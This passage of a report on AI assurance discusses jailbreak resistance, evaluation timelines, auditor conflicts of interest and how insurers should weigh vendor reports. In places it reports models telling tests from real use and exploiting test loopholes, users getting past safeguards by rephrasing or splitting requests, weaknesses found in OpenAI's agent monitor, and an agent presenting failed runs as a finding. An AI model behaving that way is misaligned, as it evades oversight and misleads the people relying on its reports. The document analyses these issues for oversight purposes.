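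That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average, compared with two or three for the older model. Safeguards that look across a user's conversations matter because they can detect repeated attempts. OpenAI says it has improved these too, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

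OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer work. Frequent retesting takes little effort and keeps old vulnerabilities fixed, but it can't find new attacks. To find those, the company uses automated attackers, its own testers and outside testers.

The best outside measurement of how long it takes to break a model's safeguards is a year old. In December 2025, AISI reported on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI had also broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. OpenAI's more recent figures fit the trend toward stronger safeguards, but they measure refusals on its own set of prompts, not how long a skilled attacker would need. They also don't show how well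 the safeguards work once a vendor has added its own instructions and tools.

Developers' internal monitoring has had less outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until late July to monitor its own AI agents, and found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but that METR hasn't verified this.

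### How long outside testers get

AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran for four days, 10–13 November 2026, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model less than a week later, and AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch. A vendor that switched its agent to the new model on launch day did so before those results were published.

AISI can run many attempts at once, but an evaluator who wants to study each attempt before designing the next could fit only about six median-length GPT-6.2 Astra runs into the four-day testing period, even working day and night. As models take on longer tasks, each test takes longer, so a fixed testing period allows less investigation.

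Apollo's access to Claude Opus 4.6 began less than two weeks before the release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testers' time to days, and that one person who tested GPT-4 for the company in 2023 had six months. These cases aren't a representative sample, since evaluators seldom publish their exact dates. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it was studying the company's rate of progress and had no release to approve or delay.

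More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. It concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. The report also found that safeguards had improved, although users could still sometimes get around them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Evidence from the rest of the year mostly supports both conclusions.

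Testing after release can make up for some of the lost time. AISI's second round of tests on Mythos Preview found a higher success rate than its first, and AIUC-1 requires outside tests of a certified agent every quarter. The most thorough audits on the AI Assurance Levels scale would be continuous. But by the time a later test finds a problem, the insurer may have been using the model for months.

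### How fast a report ages

If an ability doubles every *d* months, evidence that is *m* months old describes a system weaker than today's by a factor of

2^(m/d)

The best-known value of *d* comes from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the leading models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the longer-run figure at about 210 days, or seven months. The table uses both figures.

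| Age of the evidence | Factor if *d* is 4 months | Factor if *d* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 23 | 5.9 |

Suppose the insurer signs its contract in February 2027 based on tests from August 2026. If the best model in August could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, and that task length doubles every four months, the best model in February should complete tasks of about 28 hours half the time. Evaluators have the same problem, because a range like Zero Energy takes five months to build, and in that time the task length would grow to 2.4 times what it was.

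The formula describes the best models available, which may not include the one in the insurer's product. If the vendor has pinned its agent to the version that the evaluators tested, the model's abilities haven't grown and its factor is 1. The insurer's defences still become outdated, though, because attackers can use newer models to look for weaknesses in the agent.

Even a model whose version is fixed can become more capable if someone builds better software around it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. A test of a model with a basic harness may therefore be out of date as soon as the vendor improves its harness.

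The doubling time, *d*, also changes. ryan_greenblatt estimated it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's time horizons follow the benchmark index that METR studied, but if they did, a 1.9-fold speedup would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may also represent a small or a large gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some abilities also arrive in jumps that a smooth curve would not predict.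 For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and its successor succeeded in every completed run.

Gains on tasks that a computer can grade may also not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Handling a disputed claim is closer to messy, ordinary work than to a coding benchmark, so a doubled time horizon doesn't mean the claims agent makes half as many mistakes.

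A model's propensities and safeguards don't change at a steady rate, so they have no doubling time. A new round of training can make a model more or less likely to overstep its instructions. A safeguard that held for six months can fail the day someone posts a working jailbreak online, and the insurer's evidence for it would then be out of date, even if the test was recent.

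## Who pays the assessors, who checks them, and does it matter?

A recent, well-designed test can still mislead the insurer if the assessor had a reason to soften the result. The insurer relies on the report, but the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor.

| Assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor could lose by reporting a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
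| SOC 2 report on the vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Next year's fee |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor | Vendor | Fees for later audits |
| Yearly audit under the Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Next year's fee |
| Review by METR | Developer, by granting access | METR's donors | Access to the next model |
| Test by the UK's AI Security Institute | Developer, by granting access | British taxpayers | Access to the next model |
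| Trial by the insurer's own staff | Insurer | Insurer | Little |

Writers disagree on whether an assessor paid by the company counts as a third party. ISO and IEC look at who controls the work, so for them a SOC 2 auditor qualifies. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls an assessor a second party if it has a contract with the company it assesses. By that definition, most of the insurer's folder is second-party evidence. CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025) asks not only that the assessor have no such contract, but also that nobody limit what it investigates or how it describes the findings. A vendor that sets the scope of its own SOC 2 report limits what the auditor investigates.

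Rough numbers show how strong the temptation can be. Let F be the income an auditor expects to lose by reporting a problem, q the chance that someone later finds out the auditor hid it, and L what the auditor would lose then. Hiding the problem pays if

F > q × L

An auditor who charges a vendor $20,000 a year and expects three more years of work would lose $60,000 if the vendor left. If being caught hiding a problem would cost the auditor $1 million in other business, hiding it is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 6%. Few auditors would calculate like this, and many would refuse to hide anything at any price. But an auditor can also favour a client without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope or accepting a doubtful explanation, and hardly anyone is caught doing that.

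Assessors that take no payment from developers can still depend on them for access. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but they can refuse it access next time. Some groups depend less on developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence.

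### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the assessors comes from factories. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants used to hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

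The new system assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants, especially the worst polluters, responded by polluting less. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than the choice of auditors.

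Random assignment reduced F to nearly zero, and the rechecks raised q. Because the plants got all the changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. An insurer therefore can't conclude from the experiment that central payment would be enough without rechecks.

The findings from Gujarat probably apply best to routine AI certificates, because there are many vendors and auditors, and a lottery could match them much as it did there. Only a handful of companies develop leading models, and few teams are qualified to examine them, so a lottery would have little to choose from. The 52-point gap also came from a system that had largely broken down, while an American accountant who signs false reports can lose a licence. A second engineer can repeat a smoke measurement, and someone could likewise rerun 1,000 saved claims on a pinned version of the agent. But an accountant's opinion that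 a control was suitably designed can't be checked against a second measurement.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in companies' audits of their suppliers' factories, a setting closer to the insurer's. In nearly 17,000 audits, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer if they had audited the same factory before. The results suggest that the problem extends beyond Gujarat, though the study wasn't an experiment and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

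### What went wrong with the TRUSTe seal

Edelman found that automated tests for harmful downloads and spam rated about 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. This is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than it first appears.

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a scheme run by America's Better Business Bureaus, both charged websites for their seals. BBBOnLine examined applicants more carefully than TRUSTe did, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. So a certificate the applicant pays for can still be useful if it is hard enough to get.

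TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checking it had promised. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews of certified companies between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. Buyers could not tell, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done the review. An insurer looking at an AI certificate likewise cannot tell whether the surveillance audits and quarterly tests were done.

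### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents quickly. The customer pays Delve, and an outside audit firm signs the report. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused the company of faking much of the process. The main account, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), draws on a leaked spreadsheet and the audit reports it exposed.

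According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis of the leak found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical mistakes. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor's conclusions were identical, including a sentence with a missing word. The group also alleges that some conclusions were written before the period under examination had ended, and that reports passed controls without evidence.

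DeepDelver also describes the customer's side. The platform allegedly supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened, and a page for the customer's website that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. The quoted price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 after the customer mentioned a competitor, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test added. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long.

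Delve denies the accusations. It says that it doesn't issue reports and that independent auditors, whom customers can choose, are responsible for the opinions. It also says that what critics call pre-filled evidence is standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Delve's founders, in an April video, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots.

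Templates could explain much of the repetition. Auditors use prescribed wording for their opinions, and small software companies often have similar controls. The identical conclusions are harder to explain. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the sentence with the missing word stated that there had been no security incidents. If each of the 259 companies had just a 2% chance of an incident during its period, and the incidents were independent, the chance of no incidents at any of them would be about 0.5%. This is reason for suspicion but not proof of fraud, and it assumes that the leaked reports are genuine.

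The group alleges that over 99% of Delve's recent customers went to one of two audit firms. Delve disputes this. If it is true, the two firms had far more to lose than a single client's fee. An auditor that gets 300 clients a year from one platform, at $2,000 each, could lose $600,000 a year if its strictness annoyed the platform. The usual account of an auditor tempted to please its client leaves out this dependence on the platform.

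Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x are among the customers that have since left for rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. At least one listed company had reportedly told investors that it was "SOC 2 Type II audited" based on a Delve report, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). The start-up investor Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software and treats the allegations as fact, reports that a class action naming Delve began in a California federal court on 21 April. As of early December 2026, no court or investigator appears to have ruled on whether the reports were fake.

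### Accountants who review accountants

American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports normally undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm reviews a sample of their work. The AICPA (2026) advises firms on selecting a reviewer, so the firm under review both picks and pays its reviewer. This conflict of interest is milder than the one in the original audit, because an outside body, often the state's society of accountants, has to approve the reviewer and consider the results.

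Peer review could also miss the kind of copying that DeepDelver alleges. A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 report from a firm may find it adequate, and can't tell that the next client's report has the same conclusions. In May, the AICPA issued guidance for peer reviewers on SOC 2 engagements. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, links the guidance to the growing volume of these engagements. CertPro, a compliance company, says the guidance encourages reviewers to examine several SOC 2 reports at firms that produce a lot of them, and to look at how the firm uses templates and automation. According to WeMoral, reviewers are also supposed to watch for identical risk assessments and tests across clients.

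This should catch wholesale copying, since any two copied reports would reveal it, but it is much less likely to catch occasional copying. If a firm copies its conclusions in 30 of 300 reports and the reviewer reads five at random, the chance that at least two of the five are copies is only about 8%. A firm can also issue hundreds of reports between reviews.

The companies that sell compliance software are mostly outside this system because they are not accounting firms. The AICPA can influence them only through the auditors they work with. It has published guidance on business arrangements between auditors and these companies, and one of its vice presidents discussed the ethical risks of such arrangements with the Journal of Accountancy in a podcast.

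### New York's audits of hiring tools

A law can require audits and still produce very few. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before they use it, and must post a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller, but one of those two still pays the auditor's fee.

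The auditor's main job is to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Someone who finds no audit on a website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring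 the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, perhaps because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved. The public helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools.

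The comparison resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, except that nobody had planned it when the law was written. The Illinois audits of AI developers could go better, because the law covers only a few very large companies and the state will know which ones should have filed a report. But state officials will still have to read and question the reports.

### Assigning auditors and checking their work

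The Gujarat experiment suggests an obvious remedy, which is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding for AI evaluation. It argues that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies select. That is slightly exaggerated, because developers don't select or pay the government institutes' staff, though they do decide whether to give them access.

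Developers would object that a stranger might leak their secrets or fail to understand their systems. Drawing at random from a short list of qualified firms, and letting the developer refuse one for a stated reason, would address much of this objection. New auditors also take time to learn how a company works, which makes regular rotation expensive, though the factory audits suggest that familiarity has drawbacks too. Deciding who would run the pool is harder, because a central body would choose which assessors get work, and the companies that once lobbied their auditors would have good reason to lobby that body instead.

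Rechecks are easier to introduce because companies could keep choosing their own assessors. If a second team re-examined one report in ten and caught any problem hidden in it, the auditor in the earlier example would face an expected loss of at least $100,000 for hiding a problem to gain $60,000. For product tests, the second team might only need to rerun a random tenth of the cases. To recheck a SOC 2 report, it would need the vendor's confidential records. To recheck an evaluation of a leading model, it would need the same version with the same access, which the developer might have withdrawn by then.

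### Qualifying the assessors

Other remedies address assessors' competence. The UK government compared three in its 2025 roadmap: professional certification for individuals, quality marks for particular methods such as bias audits, and accreditation for firms. It chose to start with certifying individuals and judged that the market wasn't ready for the other two.

The roadmap objected to quality marks because experts have not settled on the best methods, so a mark could suggest agreement that doesn't exist and make firms slow to improve. Certification can also be slow and costly. Approval under the Common Criteria, a security scheme the roadmap cites, takes six months to a year on average. According to the roadmap, accreditation was difficult because AI assurance firms do such different kinds of work that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write. Accreditation does have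 an advantage in countries with a single accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, because a certifier that pays for its own inspection can't shop around for a lenient inspector.

The government said it would convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, draw up a framework of the skills assessors need and map the information they require from clients. A certification scheme for individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. Separately, an £11 million fund, open to applications from spring 2026, would support new assurance methods. It is unclear how much of its work the consortium has finished, and a British buyer can't yet look for a recognised professional title in AI assurance. When the roadmap came out, the certificates on offer were of uncertain quality, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

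Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them. The paper recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, since someone who audits a bank's lending model may know little about social media. Some interviewees also worried that standards can lead assessors to check only what the standards mention. With only 15 interviews, the study is better evidence of what practitioners disagree about than of how common each view is.

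However, qualifications don't change who pays the assessors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen employed thousands of qualified accountants and still approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. A professional body helps most if it can investigate and expel members, which raises both q and L. The roadmap's code of ethics would be voluntary, so it would do little to raise either at first.

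Some proposals go further and would license private verifiers to certify models against set requirements. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for mandatory audits by certified outside groups, with penalties for serious failures. The government would decide who can be a verifier, but developers would presumably still choose among them. Verifiers competing for a few rich clients have a reason to be lenient. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. An early version of California's SB 813, for instance, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

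The threat of lawsuits can also push auditors toward simpler questions. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* cites a commenter who told the US government that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such audits would be more consistent, but it is much easier to determine whether a vendor logs every payment than whether an agent treats policyholders fairly.

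### Who counts as independent?

The White House accord does not define auditors' independence. Desai points out that it also has no rules on conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established audit firms. The gap is still real, and some of Desai's suggested remedies, such as disclosing commercial relationships before work begins, would apply to Schellman too.

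Evaluators have proposed rules of their own. In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside teams that work inside AI companies. The signatories ask that developers neither own nor govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on the findings. They also ask that the evaluator have full control over what it writes, and that each developer admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Having several could help even if each has a conflict of interest, as long as they don't all have the same one.

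The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it has serious loopholes. An evaluator who recently left the developer, has consulted for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it could still pass the employment check. The evaluator's donors could hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also doesn't expressly prevent a competitor of the developer from controlling the evaluator.

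Most of these loopholes would be simple to close with a waiting period for former staff and fuller disclosure by donors, though strict rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may soften their findings in the hope of being invited back. No code of conduct for evaluators can fix that problem while developers control access. A law could fix it by giving qualified evaluators the right to examine a model regardless of what they said about the previous one.

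### When buyers pay

As the factory audits suggest, buyers could hire the assessor themselves. A thorough test of the claims agent might cost $200,000, which is too much for most insurers, but 100 of them could split the cost and pay $2,000 each. The group could choose the assessor, set the scope and see the full results. It would still need the vendor's cooperation, but a vendor can refuse one small customer more easily than 100.

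Insurers have paid for product testing before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, because faulty wiring was costing them money. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark is still on many appliances. But an insurer that pays nothing can also benefit from the safer products, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Underwriters Laboratories later came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

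## How should a buyer read a report and decide how far to rely on it?

Few buyers examine their vendors in any depth, and many don't know which vendors use AI. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, November 2026) reports on a survey by the trade magazine Compliance Week, in which only 38% of organisations tracked how their suppliers use or govern AI. More than half used AI to check suppliers. People who answer a compliance magazine's survey probably work for unusually careful organisations, so the 38% figure could be lower for all buyers. "Tracking" might mean anything from keeping a list to running regular tests.

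Ncontracts (2026) found that 72% of the institutions it surveyed were only partly aware of which vendors used AI, and that none felt extremely confident about managing the risk. The survey had 173 respondents, and Ncontracts sells vendor-management software to financial firms, so it benefits if its customers feel unprepared. But the survey also suggests that small teams are the reason, since 63% of the organisations had only one or two employees dedicated to this work, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Third-party risk management teams remain small while vendor use grows* (2026).

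Public bodies and private companies seem to have much the same difficulties. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, largely because most purchasing staff can't interpret them. Vendors also switch on AI features in products that customers already use, sometimes without their knowledge. These findings come from one half-day workshop of vendors, buyers, lawyers and consultants in March, so they are evidence that the problems exist but not of how common they are.

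Buyers that do check their suppliers may trust the results too much. Corporate Compliance Insights' *ProcessUnity Research Finds Third-Party Risk Management Confidence Outpaces Breach Reality* (2026) describes a survey of 1,465 people who manage supplier risk, most of it unrelated to AI. Respondents were highly confident in their assessments despite large numbers of breaches. A reviewer writing in Secjuice's *AI Vendor Vetting* found that many AI vendors had a SOC 2 report or a security certificate, which would earn them good marks from a reader who counts certificates, but often had no documents on how they developed their AI.

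### Reading the claims agent's folder

Suppose it is February 2027 and the insurer is about to sign its contract. The folder contains a SOC 2 Type II report for the year ending 30 September 2026, an AIUC-1 certificate from July with the results of a September test, and the developer's system card for the model. The vendor moved the agent to a newer model on 10 November.

Before opening any of these, the insurer should write down what it needs to be true. For example, it might need the version of the agent on sale to wrongly refuse at most 2% of valid claims under the insurer's own policy wordings. A reader can tell whether a report supports this statement because it names a version, a task and a limit, whereas almost any document would seem to support a statement that the agent is trustworthy. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0*, from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes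 audit criteria for AI, likewise has the people who will use the system write specifications, with expert advisers, before the purchasing team requests information from vendors.

Next, the insurer compares each document's scope, version and period with the claim. A SOC 2 report usually opens with the auditor's opinion and the managers' statement, followed by the system description and the list of tests. The description is the best place to start. If it covers the vendor's "claims platform" without mentioning the agent, the insurer should ask the auditor or the vendor to confirm in writing that the agent was included. Some reports end with further information from the vendor, which the auditor's opinion doesn't cover, so any AI safeguards described there may be untested.

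The period is a problem here because the SOC 2 tests and the September attack tests predate the new model. Vendors often fill the gap after a SOC 2 report with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The vendor writes this letter, not the auditor, and to be accurate, it would have to mention the change in November. The SOC 2 report is still useful evidence of how carefully the vendor approved changes up to September. The system card applies if it describes the exact version now in use.

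The insurer then looks for exclusions and exceptions. The possible effects of an exception matter more than the number of exceptions. If 2 of 25 former employees kept their logins for nine days, the vendor should be able to show that nobody used them. If 1 of 25 changes to the agent's instructions had no approval, that change could have affected every claim for weeks. If the auditor couldn't test a control because there was no occasion to use it, as when a vendor has a procedure for incidents but reports no incidents, the control hasn't passed.

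The wording of each test also matters. In a SOC 2 report, "inquired" means that the auditor asked someone, "inspected" that the auditor looked at a record, and "reperformed" that the auditor carried out the control again. An answer from staff is the weakest evidence of the three. In an evaluator's report, the equivalent details are how many attempts the evaluator made, how long they spent and what access they had. "We found no way to make the agent pay" is weak evidence if the evaluator spent only an afternoon using a demonstration account.

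Checking the assessor's standing takes less time than reading the report. State boards list licensed accountants, and accreditation bodies list the certifiers they have approved and the standards each approval covers. The insurer can also ask the assessor to confirm that the report is genuine and complete. The vendor almost certainly chose and paid the assessor. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is a reason for caution, especially if nobody rechecks the work.

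After that, the insurer lists the companies that no document covers. Many buyers never get this far. Compliance Week's *CW survey finds compliance teams struggling to scale due diligence* reports on 181 professionals surveyed in 2025, whose companies consistently checked direct suppliers but did far less to check companies further down the supply chain. The vendor may not have named all its suppliers, either. IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* cites a lawyer's view that, under EU data protection law, a vendor could face enforcement before its customer does if it fails to disclose every company handling personal data for it. The customer would have to show that it had made proper checks. The insurer should therefore ask for the full list and keep the answer as evidence. The list might include a small company that reads the text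 in policyholders' photographs.

The insurer can now decide what to accept, what to ask for and what to test itself.

| Claim the insurer needs | Best evidence in the folder | What is missing | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly refuses at most 2% of valid claims | None | Any test on its policy wordings | Tests the agent itself |
| A planted instruction can't trigger a payment above $1,000 | September attack tests | Tests since the change of model | Asks for the next quarterly test and has the payments system enforce a cap |
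| Only authorised people can open claim files | SOC 2 report | October onwards, and the photo-reading company | Accepts the report, with a bridge letter and evidence from that company |
| The model keeps to the limits of its task | System card | Tests with the vendor's tools and instructions | Gives the agent as few permissions as possible and reviews its logs |

The most important claim for policyholders has no evidence behind it at all, although the folder may run to 200 pages.

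### What a pass is worth

A report can match the claim and still be wrong, so the insurer needs a rough idea of how much a pass should raise its confidence in the vendor. Suppose 70% of vendors are sound, and an assessor passes 95% of sound vendors and 60% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 vendors, it would pass 665 of the 700 sound ones and 180 of the 300 unsound ones, so 79% of the 845 that pass would be sound. If the insurer knows only that its vendor passed, its confidence that the vendor is sound should rise only from 70% to 79%.

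If a stricter assessor passes only 10% of unsound vendors, 30 of them get through instead of 180. Then 665 of the 695 vendors that pass are sound, or 96%. Both assessors pass the same number of sound vendors, so the difference comes entirely from how many unsound ones they pass.

In general, if *s* is the share of vendors that are sound, *a* is the share of sound vendors that pass and *b* is the share of unsound vendors that pass, then

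confidence after a pass = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The table keeps *a* at 95%.

| Unsound vendors that pass | If 50% of vendors are sound | If 70% are sound | If 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 61% | 79% | 93% |
| 30% | 76% | 88% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

In the first row, unsound vendors pass as often as sound ones, so a pass adds nothing to the buyer's confidence. This happens when the assessor never examined the property the buyer cares about. For example, a vendor whose agent misreads exclusions is about as likely as any other to pass an audit of its logins. "Sound" therefore has to refer to one particular claim, and the same report can justify 96% confidence in one claim and 70% in another.

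A second pass helps only if it is independent of the first. If two independent assessors each pass 60% of unsound vendors, a pass from both would raise a buyer's confidence that a vendor is sound from 70% to 85%. If the second assessor accepted the first one's findings, confidence would stay at 79%, the level after the first pass.

### Estimating how many unsound vendors pass

That share, *b*, is hard to know because an unsound vendor that has passed may look like a sound one for years. A policyholder whose valid claim the agent refused may never complain. Assessors rarely publish which vendors fail, and a vendor that fails can fix the problem and try again, or look for a more lenient assessor. The share of vendors that are sound is uncertain for the same reasons, though an insurer that has tried a dozen similar products will have a rough idea.

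An insurer can ask for the assessor's overall pass rate, which limits how confident it can be that a vendor that passed is sound. If a share *s* of the assessed vendors are sound and a share *r* pass, that confidence can't exceed *s*/*r*, because sound vendors that pass can't make up more than *s* of all those assessed. With 70% of vendors sound and a pass rate of 98%, the limit is 71%, however thorough the assessor's methods look. With a pass rate of 75%, the limit is 93%. The right figure to ask for is the share that passed at the first attempt, because vendors that failed at first may have become sound by fixing their problems before they passed.

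Rechecking auditors' results gives better evidence. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system passed 93% of plants on smoke, but rechecks found that only 41% met the limit. A pass could therefore raise confidence that a plant met the limit from 41% to 44% at most. Nobody has published a comparable recheck of AI certificates. A group of insurers could start by re-examining 20 vendors that had passed. If all 20 were sound, the exact form of the 3/n rule for clean tests would put the share of unsound vendors among those that pass below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

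An assessor could also measure how often its testers miss faults by planting faults in some of the agents it gives them, without saying which agents. Missing one of ten planted faults would suggest that *b* is near 10%, although with so few trials it could be as high as 39%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, but the results would still be more useful to the insurer than a description of the assessor's method.

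If none of these figures is available, the insurer can work out whether knowing them would change its decision. Suppose an unsound agent would cost it $500,000. The expected loss is about $107,000 after a pass from the lenient assessor and about $22,000 after a pass from the strict one. If the insurer's own $30,000 test would catch nine out of ten unsound agents, it would reduce the expected loss by about $96,000 in the first case and $19,000 in the second. The insurer should pay for the test unless it has good reason to think the assessor is strict.

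### Testing on the buyer's own work

An acceptance test is a test the buyer runs on its own work, against a standard it has set, before committing to a product. A study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests how much a general score can leave out.

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Two of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met, on any task, the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

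Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting research reports and planning research. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results by the criteria they use for each other's work. The previous versions of the same two models tied at 65%. A buyer who treated them as interchangeable in October would have had to reconsider a month later.

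The score needs careful reading because it is only the share of grading criteria that a model met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment with limits so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A claims agent could make the same kind of mistake if it failed to open a photograph and counted the missing evidence against the policyholder.

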